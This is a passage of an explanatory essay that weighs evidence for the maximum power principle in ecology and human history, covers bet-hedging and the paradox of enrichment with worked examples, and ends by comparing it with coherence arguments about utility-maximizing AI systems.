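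Two chains of 10 kilohms each would together draw slightly more current than one, raising the figure in the table from 98% to 99% of the maximum. A rule that systems settle in the state with the most dissipation therefore favours two chains, but the experiment usually produced one. Han and colleagues answer that their law is about the fastest path at each moment, not the best final state. Their results can't settle this, because a difference of one percentage point is smaller than the variation between runs.

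Han and colleagues calculated the maximum from the voltage and the resistor before each run to avoid circular reasoning about constraints. They therefore could not adjust it to fit the result, which is a strength that most ecological studies lack.

### Do animals that use more energy do better?

If selection generally favoured greater energy flow, animals that use more energy should tend to survive better or have more young than other members of their species. Biologists have tested this in many species, most often by measuring resting metabolic rate, the rate at which an inactive animal uses energy. Arnold, Delean and colleagues (2021) statistically combined earlier studies in a meta-analysis and reported no consistent relation between resting metabolic rate and fitness or performance in animals.

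This is a serious problem for the simple claim that using more energy is better, but a smaller one for Odum and Pinkerton's claim, because resting metabolism is mostly upkeep. It corresponds to the sugar that a plant respires, not to the sugar it has left for growth. An animal with a high resting rate may have larger organs that let it digest more food, or it may just need more energy to maintain itself.

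Van Valen made a similar distinction in 1976, when he proposed as a law that natural selection maximizes "expansive energy", the energy available for growth and reproduction after maintenance and waste. He estimated that this was only about 2% of the energy that either a modern human or a palm tree controls. Because the share is so small, total energy use is a poor guide to expansive energy. If one animal takes in 100 units and uses 98 for maintenance or loses them as waste, while another takes in 110 and uses or loses 109, the second takes in 10% more energy but has half as much left for growth and reproduction.

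Van Valen listed several conditions for his law. Extra energy must lead to more growth or reproduction, which it does not in an old tree whose upkeep is too large. Circumstances before and after selection must be similar enough for the favoured trait to remain useful. Rivals must also not interfere with one another too much. He compared interference to the prisoner's dilemma, the game theory example in which two players each do better by harming the other but both end up worse off, like the two plants with oversized roots. His law therefore applies to each competitor separately and allows their total energy to fall.

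He also used the law to explain warm-blooded animals. A mammal uses several times as much energy as a reptile of the same size. A habitat that supplies 1,000 units of food a day might support 100 reptiles that need 10 units each or 20 mammals that need 50. Selection could still favour the mammals if their warm bodies help them obtain food and raise young. Each animal would then use more energy, but the total would stay at 1,000 units. The spread of warm-blooded animals is therefore good evidence that selection can favour high power in individuals, but it does not show that the ecosystem's energy flow increased.

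### The history of life

Supporters often point out that large, active animals and productive forests appeared late in the history of life. Vermeij (2019) argues in *Power, Competition, and the Nature of History* that the power of ecosystems and of life as a whole has risen in steps. He attributes the rise to the cumulative effects of competition and cooperation, and to the large influence of the most powerful competitors on everything around them. If he is right, the history of life fits what Lotka expected.

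Van Valen concluded that the total energy available to living things worldwide had been roughly constant since at least the middle of the Precambrian, the long period before most animal fossils. He based this on evidence from organic carbon, in which plants and microbes store energy. A small part of this carbon ends up buried in sediment, and its burial appeared to balance the oxidation of old organic carbon in newly exposed rocks. The relative amounts of two forms of carbon also suggested that organic matter had made up a roughly constant share of buried carbon for more than three billion years.

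Other measurements suggested the opposite. In rocks from the Russian Platform, the concentration of organic carbon roughly tripled between two billion years ago and the Paleozoic, when animals moved onto land, and then roughly doubled. Van Valen considered this weaker evidence, because the concentration also depends on how much sand and mud settled with the carbon.

Van Valen's own evidence also has a gap. Burial equals the difference between the carbon that living things fix and the carbon they use up. One unit is buried whether they fix 100 units and use 99 or fix 200 and use 199, although twice as much energy passes through in the second case. Van Valen thought such a close match between fixing and use was implausible, but a constant rate of burial can't rule it out. His 1976 conclusion is therefore a reason to doubt that energy flow has risen steadily, but it falls well short of showing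 that it hasn't.

Even a constant total energy flow would not refute Lotka, because he predicted a rise only while an unused surplus remains. Animals, fungi and most microbes have hardly any surplus left. Van Valen pointed out that much less than 1% of the carbon fixed by plants escapes being eaten, decomposed or burned. Plants still have a surplus, since much sunlight falls on desert and open ocean, but a lack of water and nutrients could have stopped them from using it and kept the total constant. In that case, competition continued for hundreds of millions of years with little effect on total energy flow, which is consistent with Lotka's argument but not explained by it.

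According to Hall and McWhirter, a study by Timothy Lenton and colleagues identifies six energy revolutions and tries to estimate how much each added to the energy supply of life or of human societies. Three occurred before humans existed: the origin of photosynthesis that does not release oxygen, the origin of photosynthesis that does, and the spread of photosynthesis to organisms with more complex cells. The other three are the human use of fire, farming and the Industrial Revolution.

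These events fit Lotka's third step well, because in each case some organism gained access to energy that had gone unused. However, Lenton and colleagues do not mention maximum power or maximum entropy production, and they chose six revolutions that increased energy supply, so their list could only show increases. A test of the principle would also have to include innovations that reduced energy use and those that increased it but died out.

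*Natural reward as the fundamental macroevolutionary force* suggests a different process behind such steps. The first lineage to open up a new resource spreads and is then hard to displace, even if a later arrival could use the resource better. Mass extinctions remove established lineages and give others a chance. On this account, energy use would rise in bursts after inventions and extinctions, with little change in between. Lotka's argument also allows bursts, but it gives competition among existing users a larger role once the resource is open. A list of the revolutions can't distinguish the two accounts, but dated evidence of how energy use changed between revolutions would help.

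The rise may also be a by-product of complexity, if complex organisms spread for other reasons, such as better defence or better senses. Life also started out small and simple, so the power of the most powerful organism had little room to fall. Even if lineages had been as likely to lose power as to gain it, the maximum would eventually have risen far above that of the first cells. Bacteria remain very successful, so the rise in the maximum does not mean that life in general moved toward high power.

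The most useful evidence would come from cases where complexity and energy use don't change together. Many parasites have lost organs that their free-living ancestors had. If these simpler forms succeeded mainly when they turned more energy into offspring, useful power would explain their success better than complexity. If they succeeded while their useful power fell, neither would explain it.

### The history of societies

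Hall and McWhirter extend the argument to human history. They reproduce a list of machines that runs from a person pushing a lever (0.05 horsepower) through Watt's steam engine (40 horsepower) to the power stations of the 1970s (around 1.5 million horsepower). They also report that fossil fuel use has grown nearly 800-fold since 1750. They call the record "powerful historical evidence" that societies have evolved in line with the principle.

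The growth is clear, but its cause is uncertain. A list of landmark machines includes the most powerful ones and omits those that succeeded by using less energy, such as efficient lamps. The growth in fuel use also reflects a larger population. People had discovered large stores of coal and oil, and they would have had good reasons to burn them for heating, transport and manufacturing even if there had been a single society with no competitors.

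Odum's view that frugal societies lose out while fuel is abundant depends on competition between societies. To test it, a historian would have to compare societies with similar access to fuel and find out whether the ones that used more displaced or outgrew the others. The comparison would have to account for population, trade, disease and military organization, which can affect both a society's energy use and its success.

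Odum's forecast also switches between energy flux and useful power. Suppose one country uses 100 units of fuel and turns 30% into useful work, while a thriftier one uses 70 units and turns 50% into useful work. The thriftier country has less energy flux but more useful power, 35 units against 30. Odum and Pinkerton's 1955 version of the principle would therefore favour it. That version supports Odum's warning about thrift only where saving fuel also reduces useful output.

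Near the end of his life, in *A Prosperous Way Down*, Odum argued that selection would favour more efficient societies once fossil fuels began to run short. This is consistent with what he and Pinkerton wrote about scarcity. But without a measure of when fuel stops being abundant, the success of either a wasteful or a thrifty society would fit the argument, because fuel could be called abundant in the first case and scarce in the second. Odum also thought that people were free to choose what they did, and that selection would act on the results.

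Han and colleagues go much further, extending the exponential growth in human energy use to about the year 2600, when it would equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth. They regard such growth as a consequence of maximum entropy production for any long-lived technological society, and describe it as "not optional or cultural". Their curve fits about two hundred years of data, mostly from the period when societies were first opening up fossil fuels. The silver flakes had a fixed voltage source and could not make choices, so they provide no reason to think that human energy use will keep growing.

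### Which evidence carries the most weight

The table lists the evidence from most to least informative about whether selection favours useful energy flow. The last column gives the rival explanation that seems hardest to rule out.

| Evidence | Do rivals compete for the same energy? | Can they pass on their differences? | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeLong's protist competitions | Yes | Yes | The winner survives on less food |
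| Metabolic rate and fitness | Sometimes | Partly | Resting rate measures upkeep |
| Cai, Montague and Davis's microcosms | Within each microcosm | Yes, for the algae | Existing algae adjust to the light |
| Han and colleagues' silver flakes | Yes | No | The circuit allows only one chain |
| Net photosynthesis in Puerto Rico | Not between elevations | Yes, for the trees | Temperature and cloud |
| Energy use in the history of life | Sometimes | Yes | Complexity, or new resources |
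| Energy use in human history | Sometimes | Through copying | Useful fuel became available |

The protist competitions are at the top of the table because only they combine competition, inheritance and a successful prediction of the winner. But they used small populations in simple cultures, and the claims about forests and economies rest on the evidence in the lower half of the table. The most valuable next step would be to repeat the protist experiments with prey that regrow, measure each culture's oxygen use directly, and choose pairs for which power, biomass and R* predict different winners.

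## When changing conditions favour restraint over power

A competition in a steady culture can't show how a high-power species fares when conditions change from year to year. A lineage can then benefit from holding something back, even if this lowers its average output over the long run. Biologists have a theory of this strategy, called bet-hedging, and some evidence for it from plants and bacteria.

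### Why averages mislead

Populations grow by multiplication. If 100 plants double in a good year and then fall to a tenth in a bad one, they go from 100 to 200 to 20. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, of 2 and 0.1 is 1.05, which suggests slow growth, but the population has shrunk by 80%. The geometric mean gives the right answer. It is the constant yearly multiplier that would lead to the same final number, here √(2 × 0.1), or about 0.45. If a lineage multiplies by *a* in good years and *b* in bad ones, and a fraction *p* of years are bad, its long-run growth per year is

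*a*¹⁻ᵖ × *b*ᵖ.

Suppose a high-power lineage puts everything into growth, so its population multiplies by 2 in good years and by 0.1 in bad ones. A restrained lineage keeps reserves, and its population multiplies by 1.5 in good years and by 0.8 in bad ones. The figures in the last column are for lineages that start with 100 individuals and have exactly the stated share of bad years.

| Bad years | Lineage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Number after ten years |
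|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten | High-power | 1.81 | 1.48 | 5,120 |
| One in ten | Restrained | 1.43 | 1.41 | 3,075 |
| One in five | High-power | 1.62 | 1.10 | 256 |
| One in five | Restrained | 1.36 | 1.32 | 1,640 |

In each good year, the high-power lineage gains on the restrained one by a factor of 2/1.5, or about 1.33. In each bad year, the restrained lineage gains by a factor of 0.8/0.1, or 8. It takes about 7.2 good years to make up for one bad one, so the lineages do equally well when about 12% of years (one in 8.2) are bad.

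The high-power lineage has the higher arithmetic mean annual growth factor as long as fewer than 42% of years are bad. With one bad year in four, that mean is still 1.53, yet in the long run the lineage shrinks by about 5% a year. This is possible because a few lineages that get long runs of good years raise the mean, while most lineages dwindle.

*Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* defines bet-hedging as a strategy that raises a genotype's geometric mean fitness while lowering its arithmetic mean. The organism accepts lower average success in return for less variation. The restrained lineage is a bet-hedger when between 12% and 42% of years are bad. Above 42%, it has the higher arithmetic mean as well, and *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* points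 out that playing safe needs no special explanation when it gives the higher average.

This is a problem for the maximum power principle if the multipliers reflect how much useful power each gram of organism achieves, because the lineage with less average power prevails when one year in five is bad. A supporter can correctly reply that the restrained lineage becomes far more numerous, and so ends up with more useful power in total. But selection is then raising long-run growth. To predict that, the supporter would have to average the logarithm of each year's growth instead of the power itself, which gives bad years much more weight because a 90% loss takes more than three doublings to reverse.

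The geometric mean is not a perfect guide to survival either. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations that started with 100 individuals. In one set of simulations they held the geometric mean at 0.95, at which every population eventually dies out, and varied how much growth fluctuated. More populations lasted 100 generations when growth fluctuated more, presumably because a shrinking population needs a run of luck to last that long. The best strategy can therefore depend on the length of the period considered. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* nevertheless defends the logarithmic average for limited periods, even when there is a risk of extinction. The dispute is mostly about populations near extinction. For growing lineages, as in the table, the geometric mean is still the sensible first estimate.

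### Seeds that stay in the ground

Desert annuals live for one season, and a drought can kill them all before they set seed. If all of a plant's seeds sprout in the same year, one drought can end its lineage. Theorists predicted in the 1960s that a plant would do better in the long run if some of its seeds stayed dormant, according to *Bet-hedging and variability in plant development*.

Suppose a seed that sprouts produces 5 new seeds in a wet year and none in a drought, while one that stays dormant has an 80% chance of surviving the year. The table shows the yearly multiplier for three kinds of plant.

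| Share of seeds that sprout | Wet year | Drought | Arithmetic mean, drought one year in five | Geometric mean, drought one year in five | Geometric mean, drought one year in two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.00 | 0 | 4.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 76% | 3.99 | 0.19 | 3.23 | 2.18 | 0.88 |
| 40% | 2.48 | 0.48 | 2.08 | 1.79 | 1.09 |

A plant whose seeds all sprout has the highest arithmetic mean success, but it disappears in the first drought. With a drought every five years, the best share of seeds to sprout is about 76%, and with one every two years it falls to about 40%. So plants whose success varies more should keep more seeds dormant.

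Desert Laboratory's *bet hedging seed banks* summarizes 21 years of records from Tumamoc, in Arizona. Growing-season rainfall drove the yearly changes in reproduction, and some species were more sensitive to it than others. A smaller share of seeds sprouted in species whose reproductive success varied more, as bet-hedging theory predicts.

This is good evidence, because the theory came decades before the data and predicted the direction of the pattern. But it rests on a comparison between species, which differ in other ways too. For example, a species that suffers badly in dry years might have seeds that sprout only after heavy rain. Such seeds would be responding to a cue rather than hedging against an unpredictable year. An experimenter could distinguish the two by giving all the seeds the same ideal conditions and counting how many still do not sprout.

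### Cells that stop growing

In a population of genetically identical bacteria, a few cells stop growing for a time. These persister cells can survive an antibiotic that kills the others, and then restart the population. *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals* gives their share in a fast-growing population of *E. coli* as one cell in a million. But *Extreme Antibiotic Persistence via Heterogeneity-Generating Mutations Targeting Translation* reports that in *E. coli* populations that have stopped growing, nearly all the cells can be persistent, at least against one class of antibiotics.

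Cells do not inherit the persister state, since a population grown from a single persister has the usual share of persisters. But mutations can raise or lower that share, as *Phenotypic heterogeneity in persisters* points out, so selection can act on it.

Persisters, the idle cells that survive antibiotics, can rescue a bacterial population while barely slowing its growth. If one cell in a million is a persister, a population of a billion leaves about 1,000 survivors, and 20 doublings bring it back to a billion. Between treatments, the idle cells reduce growth by only about one part in a million. This supports the view that selection can maintain idle capacity, but it is little evidence that selection would do so if the idle capacity greatly reduced power.

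It is also uncertain whether persisters evolved as a reserve. Mathé-Hubert, Amia and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Bacterial Persistence to Antibiotics during a 50,000-Generation Experiment*, describe the alternative that cells make a certain minimum of errors, some of which lock them into low activity. *Persisters—as elusive as ever* calls a similar idea the "Persistence as Stuff Happens" hypothesis and says that it is extremely difficult to prove that a trait evolved for hedging bets. A share of one in a million is about what rare accidents might produce.

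Laboratory evolution experiments with bacteria are more convincing on this point. *Environmental fluctuations and their effects* describes populations of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that evolved random switching between forms when their environment continually favoured new ones. So bet-hedging can evolve where it did not exist before. But conditions that reward novelty in every round are unusually favourable to bet-hedging, and the experiment doesn't show how often it evolves in nature.

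### Living on very little energy

Microbes in sediment below the seafloor live on extremely little power. *Widespread energy limitation to life in global subseafloor sediments* estimates the power each cell uses by dividing the total power used in a layer of sediment by the number of cells there. The median is 3.32 × 10⁻²⁰ watts per cell, less than a hundredth of the lowest maintenance power measured in experiments. About 84% of the cells live on less than the lowest earlier estimate of what life in natural settings needs.

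These cells show that survival does not require high power in absolute terms. But the maximum power principle concerns what is possible within constraints, and a cell that needed a thousand times as much energy would starve there. *Power limits for microbial life* (LaRowe and Amend, 2015) presents a model of sediment from the South Pacific Gyre in which the power that microbes use is directly linked to the amount of biomass present. Energy supply seems to limit how much can live there, so this is Lotka's case of scarcity, in which using energy sparingly is an advantage.

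The cells also don't obviously have any spare capacity. *Survival of the fewest* describes dormant cells as using their energy mostly to repair and replace damaged molecules instead of growing. An organism that needs almost all the energy it takes in for repair is restrained but has little to spare. The sediments are therefore better evidence for restraint than for Holling's argument about reserves.

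### Metabolic rate and extinction

Fossils can show which species survived over much longer periods. In *Metabolic rates, climate and macroevolution*, Strotz, Saupe and colleagues (2018) studied 299 species of bivalves and gastropods (clams, snails and their relatives) from the western Atlantic over roughly the last five million years, 178 of which had become extinct. They estimated each species' resting metabolic rate from the size of its shells and the sea temperature given by a climate model.

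In both groups, the extinct species had higher estimated metabolic rates than the survivors. The difference came mainly from species with small geographic ranges. It was not statistically significant among widespread species, so a wide range may protect a species regardless of its metabolic rate.

In *Differences in extinction selectivity and their relationship to functional traits*, Rojas-Ariza, Strotz and Lieberman (2026) compared metabolic rate with traits such as feeding type and shell ornament in 105 of the same species. The odds of survival fell by about 11% for each extra milliwatt of resting metabolism. If that rate holds across the whole range, a species using 10 milliwatts more has about a third of the odds of survival. The estimate was uncertain enough that the true effect could be close to zero. The pattern was consistent only for bivalves, because no model of the gastropods alone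 passed the team's checks.

Because the metabolic rates are calculated partly from shell size, it is hard to tell from the study whether high metabolism or large bodies made a species vulnerable. *Body-size evolution in gastropods across the Plio-Pleistocene extinction in the western Atlantic* found a different pattern for size in the same region and period, although the two data sets are not directly comparable. The mollusc result is therefore not settled for gastropods.

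Rojas-Ariza and colleagues think the closing of the Isthmus of Panama, about three million years ago, may explain the pattern, because nutrients and algal growth then declined in nearby waters. Species with high upkeep would have suffered most when food ran short. If so, the molluscs fit Lotka's distinction between abundance and scarcity quite well. They are a weaker objection to Odum because, as in the studies of living animals, resting metabolism is mostly upkeep.

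Strotz and colleagues also compared whole assemblages of molluscs from different periods and found no significant change in metabolic rate, despite the extinctions. New species, immigrants or larger populations of existing species could have made up for those that disappeared. They compared only a few periods, but the evidence suggests that differences in survival between species did not lower the metabolic rate of the community as a whole.

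### When more food is dangerous

In all these cases the bad years come from outside the system, but high energy flow can also create them. In 1971 the ecologist Michael Rosenzweig showed that, in predator-prey models, giving the prey more food can make both populations swing so widely that they risk extinction. Ecologists call this the paradox of enrichment.

Let *K* be the number of prey that the habitat could support without predators, *R*\* the number of prey at which predators just replace their losses, and *H* the number at which a predator eats at half its maximum rate. In the standard model, the two populations settle at steady numbers as long as

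*K* < 2*R*\* + *H*.

Above that limit, the populations cycle because each predator can eat only so fast. If prey become slightly more numerous, each predator eats only a little more, so the prey can multiply faster than they are eaten. Crowding soon slows their growth when *K* is small, but when *K* is large they keep multiplying until many more predators have grown up. These predators then eat the prey down to very low numbers and starve. The extra food doesn't raise the balance point of the prey, *R*\*, because that depends on the predator.

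If *R*\* is 20 and *H* is 30, the limit is 70, so a habitat that supports 60 prey is stable. If a new type of predator with an *R*\* of 10 then displaces the first, as the *R*\* rule predicts, the limit falls to 50 and the same habitat produces cycles. Competition among predators can therefore make a stable system unstable, even if the winner's only advantage is that it uses its food more efficiently. *Confronting the Paradox of Enrichment to the Metacommunity Perspective* describes a more general "principle of energy flux", in which any increase in the flow of energy from prey to predator, relative to the predator's death rate, risks destabilizing the system.

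Clear evidence for the paradox of enrichment comes only from small laboratory systems, such as algae with rotifers or bacteria with ciliates. According to *The role of mathematical modelling in understanding prokaryotic predation*, extra nutrients generally destabilize predators and prey in uniform surroundings such as a chemostat, but usually not in varied ones. Hiding places or predators getting in one another's way could explain the difference. *The Demographic-Wealth model for cliodynamics* adds that ecologists have rarely seen the effect in real ecosystems and that several experiments failed to find it. The paradox is a sound objection to the idea that more energy always makes a system safer, but it is not evidence that nature selects against high energy flow, because competition may itself produce an unstable pair of species.

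### From lineages to ecosystems

Dormant seeds carry the genes of the plant that made them, so the reserve benefits that plant's own descendants. In a food web, by contrast, turtles and snakes may keep alligators fed when the fish die, but they don't leave more young by providing this alternative route. Overhead in Ulanowicz's sense is a property of the whole network, and no single lineage inherits it.

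An ecosystem can still gain resilience as a by-product of traits that benefit its members. If a drought kills every growing annual in a desert, the vegetation regrows from dormant seeds, which evolved because they helped each species survive. Even if resistance to a seed-borne disease would be useful to the whole ecosystem, the vegetation would have no such protection unless it also helped individual plants.

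Even within a population, restraint may disappear before its advantage takes effect. King and Masel (2007), in *The Evolution of Bet-Hedging Adaptations to Rare Scenarios*, note that evolution should favour the highest geometric mean in an infinite population, but that selection may be too weak to do so when some conditions are rare. Suppose a habitat holds 1,000 individuals, half from the high-power lineage in the first example and half from the restrained one. A disaster strikes one year in 50 on average and kills every high-power individual, so only the restrained lineage can last over a long enough period. But the high-power lineage gains by a factor of 1.33 in each good year, so after 24 good years in a row fewer than one restrained individual would remain. The chance of such a run is about 62%. In most cases, therefore, only high-power individuals are left when the disaster strikes,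 and the whole population dies. With a million individuals, the restrained lineage takes 48 good years to disappear, and the chance of that falls to 38%.

Libby and Ratcliff (2019), in *Shortsighted Evolution Constrains the Efficacy of Long-Term Bet Hedging*, found a similar effect in simulated bacteria. Each cell had one of two forms, and each disaster killed all cells of one form. Offspring sometimes switched form, so a lineage that switched often usually had cells of both forms. When lineages lived alone, those whose offspring switched at least 10% of the time rarely died out within 100,000 rounds, while those whose offspring switched 2.5% of the time or less always did.

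The outcome changed when frequent and slow switchers shared a population of limited size and disasters tended to strike the same form several times in a row. During such a run, frequent switchers kept producing cells of the form being killed. The slow switchers displaced them, but then had no cells of the other form when the disasters began to strike their own. Libby and Ratcliff call this a form of "evolutionary suicide". Dividing the population into groups that exchanged migrants reduced the risk of extinction, because survivors from one group could repopulate another.

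### What decides the outcome

How often bad years come matters only in combination with how severe they are. If the high-power lineage does *g* times as well as the restrained one in good years and the restrained one does *s* times as well in bad years, restraint has the higher long-run growth when the share of bad years exceeds

ln *g* / (ln *g* + ln *s*).

The table keeps the other multipliers from the first example and changes only what a bad year does to the high-power lineage.

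| High-power lineage in a bad year | Restraint wins when bad years exceed |
|---|---|
| Falls to 40% | 29% |
| Falls to 10% | 12% |
| Falls to 1% | 6% |
| Falls to 0.1% | 4% |

Severe shocks favour restraint even when they are uncommon, but long gaps between them give the high-power lineage more time to displace the restrained one. Displacement takes longer if the high-power lineage has only a small advantage in good years. With an advantage of 5% a year, it would need about 142 good years, instead of 24, to reduce the restrained lineage to less than one individual in 1,000.

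For selection to favour restraint, the lineage that saves reserves must also be able to keep them, as with private rather than shared batteries. Suppose rivals can raid the restrained lineage's stores, so that both lineages multiply by 0.45 in a bad year. The restrained lineage then has no advantage in bad years and still grows more slowly in good ones, so it loses no matter how often bad years occur.

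Persister cells face a milder version of this problem, because neighbours can use the food that an idle cell leaves. In *Is Bacterial Persistence a Social Trait?*, Gardner, West and Griffin (2007) used a model to predict that selection would favour persistence more strongly when resources are scarce and when the neighbours are relatives.

For Holling's African grassland, these variables are all measurable. Ecologists would need to know how much faster the productive grasses spread in ordinary years, how much better the deep-rooted ones survive drought, how often droughts come, and whether neighbouring plants can take the water and nutrients that the deep-rooted grasses leave unused.

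## How the principle compares with coherence arguments for utility maximizers

Coherence arguments link inconsistent choices to sure losses. Writers on AI safety have used them to predict how advanced AI systems will behave, arguing that competition and training will eliminate systems that waste resources. The surviving systems would then behave as if they were maximizing something, as Lotka and Odum concluded living things do.

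### Expected utility

A utility function gives each outcome a number that represents how much an agent wants it. When the agent is unsure what an action will lead to, the action's expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability:

EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s*) × *U*(outcome of *a* in *s*).

Here *s* stands for each possible state of the world, and *P*(*s*) is how probable the agent thinks it is.

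Suppose a farmer rates a good wheat harvest at 100 and a failed one at 10. Millet succeeds whatever the weather, and she rates it at 60. If she thinks there is a 70% chance of rain, wheat has an expected utility of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 73, so she plants wheat. At a 50% chance of rain, wheat scores only 55, so she plants millet. The ratings depend on her own preferences, and a poorer farmer who would starve after a failed harvest might rate it at −200 and choose millet even at a 70% chance of rain.

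The farmer doesn't have to do these sums. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent behaves as if it maximized expected utility whenever its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
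- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up a certain B for a gamble between A and C when the risk of C is small enough, but not when the risk is large enough.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting some third thing instead.

A coherence argument tries to show that an agent that breaks one of these conditions will pay for it.

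### A money pump

The standard example is an agent that has intransitive preferences. It prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 unit of money for each swap to something it prefers. It starts with A and 100 units of money.

| Swap | Holds afterwards | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | A | 100 |
| A for C | C | 99 |
| C for B | B | 98 |
| B for A | A | 97 |

The agent prefers the result of each swap, but after three swaps it has what it started with, minus 3 units of money. After 33 rounds it has A and 1 unit of money left. Philosophers call this a money pump. Riley Harris, summarizing the philosopher Adam Bales's paper *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, gives a shorter version in which an agent pays $1 to swap an apple for an orange and another $1 to swap back.

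In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, describes someone who wastes taxi rides by travelling in circles between three cities. He stresses that the argument doesn't tell us which city to prefer. The cities can be ranked in six ways, and any of these rankings would stop the circling.

### From losses to survivors

According to Harris, Stephen Omohundro suggested in 2008 that AI systems will maximize expected utility because they would otherwise accept trades that guarantee a loss. This is a reason for an agent to be coherent, but it supports a prediction only if something removes or changes incoherent agents.

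Suppose two types of trading program each start with 100 units of money and earn 5% a week, but one type has cyclic preferences and loses 3% a week to a money pump. After 100 weeks the coherent type has about 13,150 units and the cyclic type about 720. If a program's money pays for the computers it runs on, nearly all the computers will soon be running coherent programs, even if nobody tries to remove the cyclic ones.

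In *Selection Theorems* (2021), John Wentworth proposed a research programme based on arguments of this sort, to work out what kinds of goals and beliefs selection will produce in a broad range of environments. According to his companion post, *Some existing selection theorems*, coherence results typically show that a strategy that doesn't amount to maximizing expected utility is strictly dominated, meaning that some other strategy does better. If there are enough strategies to choose from, and selection can reach the better ones, it should produce something close to a utility maximizer. He adds that the results usually assume a resource that works like money, and that they apply most easily to financial markets.

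One result on his list, the Kelly criterion, is directly about selection. Suppose gamblers make a long series of independent bets and can stake any share of their wealth on each. Those who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth will, with probability 1, have the highest long-run growth rate. The table shows a bet that pays back double the stake with probability 60% and nothing otherwise.

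| Share of wealth staked | Growth of average wealth per bet | Typical long-run growth per bet | Money after 60 wins and 40 losses, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% | 749 |
| 50% | 10% | −3.3% | 3 |
| 100% | 20% | Ruin | 0 |

The same arithmetic applies to desert plants that keep some of their seeds dormant. This argument comes closest to the maximum power principle of all the arguments for utility maximization discussed here, because it specifies what the survivors maximize, but its conditions are narrow. Wentworth points out that it gives nobody a reason to want logarithmic wealth. It shows only that, if its assumptions hold, the gamblers we see will be those who act as if they wanted it.

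### Any behaviour fits some utility function

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that a coherent agent could do anything. For any sequence of actions, we can invent a utility function that gives 1 to that sequence and 0 to every other. The agent in the money pump might have wanted to hold C at noon, B at one o'clock and A at two, and thought this worth 3 units. If every behaviour is consistent with maximizing expected utility, we can't predict what an AI system will do from knowing that it does so, or even tell whether it pursues goals in the ordinary sense.

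AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts this as a point of logic. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* does too, but argues that Shah missed an important connection between coherence and goals.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, tried to supply the connection. She agrees that coherence rules out no behaviour, but thinks it can still make some behaviours more likely. She also argues that behaviour that looks coherent from outside may come from conflicting preferences. In one of her examples, two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is happily talking. In the other couple, one person wants to go to the mountains and the other to the sea, and neither will give in. Both cars stay parked, but we'd expect only the second couple to settle their disagreement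 and drive off.

Another example is an AI assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for limiting the membership to evenings. It now pays $6 a week for a membership with morning classes its owner can't attend. Some odd utility function would justify these choices, but if the assistant just wants good memberships and low prices, and weighs them inconsistently, it has a reason to change.

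Grace describes three ways in which such losses could make agents more coherent. The agent might reform itself, the people or processes that produce it might correct it, or coherent agents might outcompete it. She expects a reformed agent to resemble its old self with less waste, so reform would tend to make it more effective at pursuing roughly the goals it already had. For example, an agent that valued a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones would probably settle on about twelve rather than acquire an unrelated desire.

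This is a good answer to Shah if the agent has something like preferences inside it, separate from its behaviour. Grace admits that it isn't always clear whether an agent does, and that nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is. It hasn't been strong enough to make humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. Her conclusion is much weaker, and easier to believe, than a prediction that advanced AI systems will be utility maximizers.

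### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley raises a different objection in *There are no coherence theorems*. He argues that no theorem shows that an agent must be representable as an expected utility maximizer to avoid dominated strategies. The theorems usually cited assume that the agent's preferences are complete, and an agent with incomplete preferences can also avoid sure losses.

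Suppose Ana and Ben move house only if both want to. Their choices are a sound house by the sea, the same house with a leaking roof, and a flat in town. Ana ranks them in that order. Ben likes the flat best, then the sound house, then the leaking one.

| Where they live | Offered the sound house | Offered the leaking house | Offered the flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound house | – | Both refuse | Ana refuses |
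| Leaking house | Both accept | – | Ana refuses |
| Flat | Ben refuses | Ben refuses | – |

Nobody can drain this couple's money by offering them a cycle of moves, because every move they accept leaves both of them better off. But no single utility function over the three homes fits their choices. They won't swap the flat for the sound house or the reverse, so the two would need equal utility. The same is true of the flat and the leaking house, so all three would need equal utility. But the couple would gladly leave the leaking house for the sound one.

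One person can also have gaps of this kind. If she has no preference between the flat and either house, she might swap the sound house for the flat and then the flat for the leaking house, and end up worse off. She can prevent this by refusing anything worse than an option she has already given up. That rule requires a memory, and it makes her choices depend on what she was offered before. DragonGod, reviewing Wentworth's proposal, lists this dependence on the past among the things coherence theorems leave out. The theorems assume preferences that are complete, constant over time and independent of the path the agent took.

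This matters for financial markets as well as housing puzzles. *Some existing selection theorems* calls markets the prime example of a system whose strategy no other strategy dominates, but economists have found that a market does not in general behave like a single utility maximizer. Wentworth thinks a committee of utility maximizers is a better model, although he had a proof only for the case without uncertainty.

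A reader commenting on *There are no coherence theorems* objects that the essay defines a coherence theorem too narrowly. The reader would count any result that links avoiding some self-defeating behaviour to some kind of consistency, a looser definition they credit to Yudkowsky. Adopting this definition may settle what to call the theorems, but it doesn't restore the conclusion that agents who avoid sure losses must have complete preferences.

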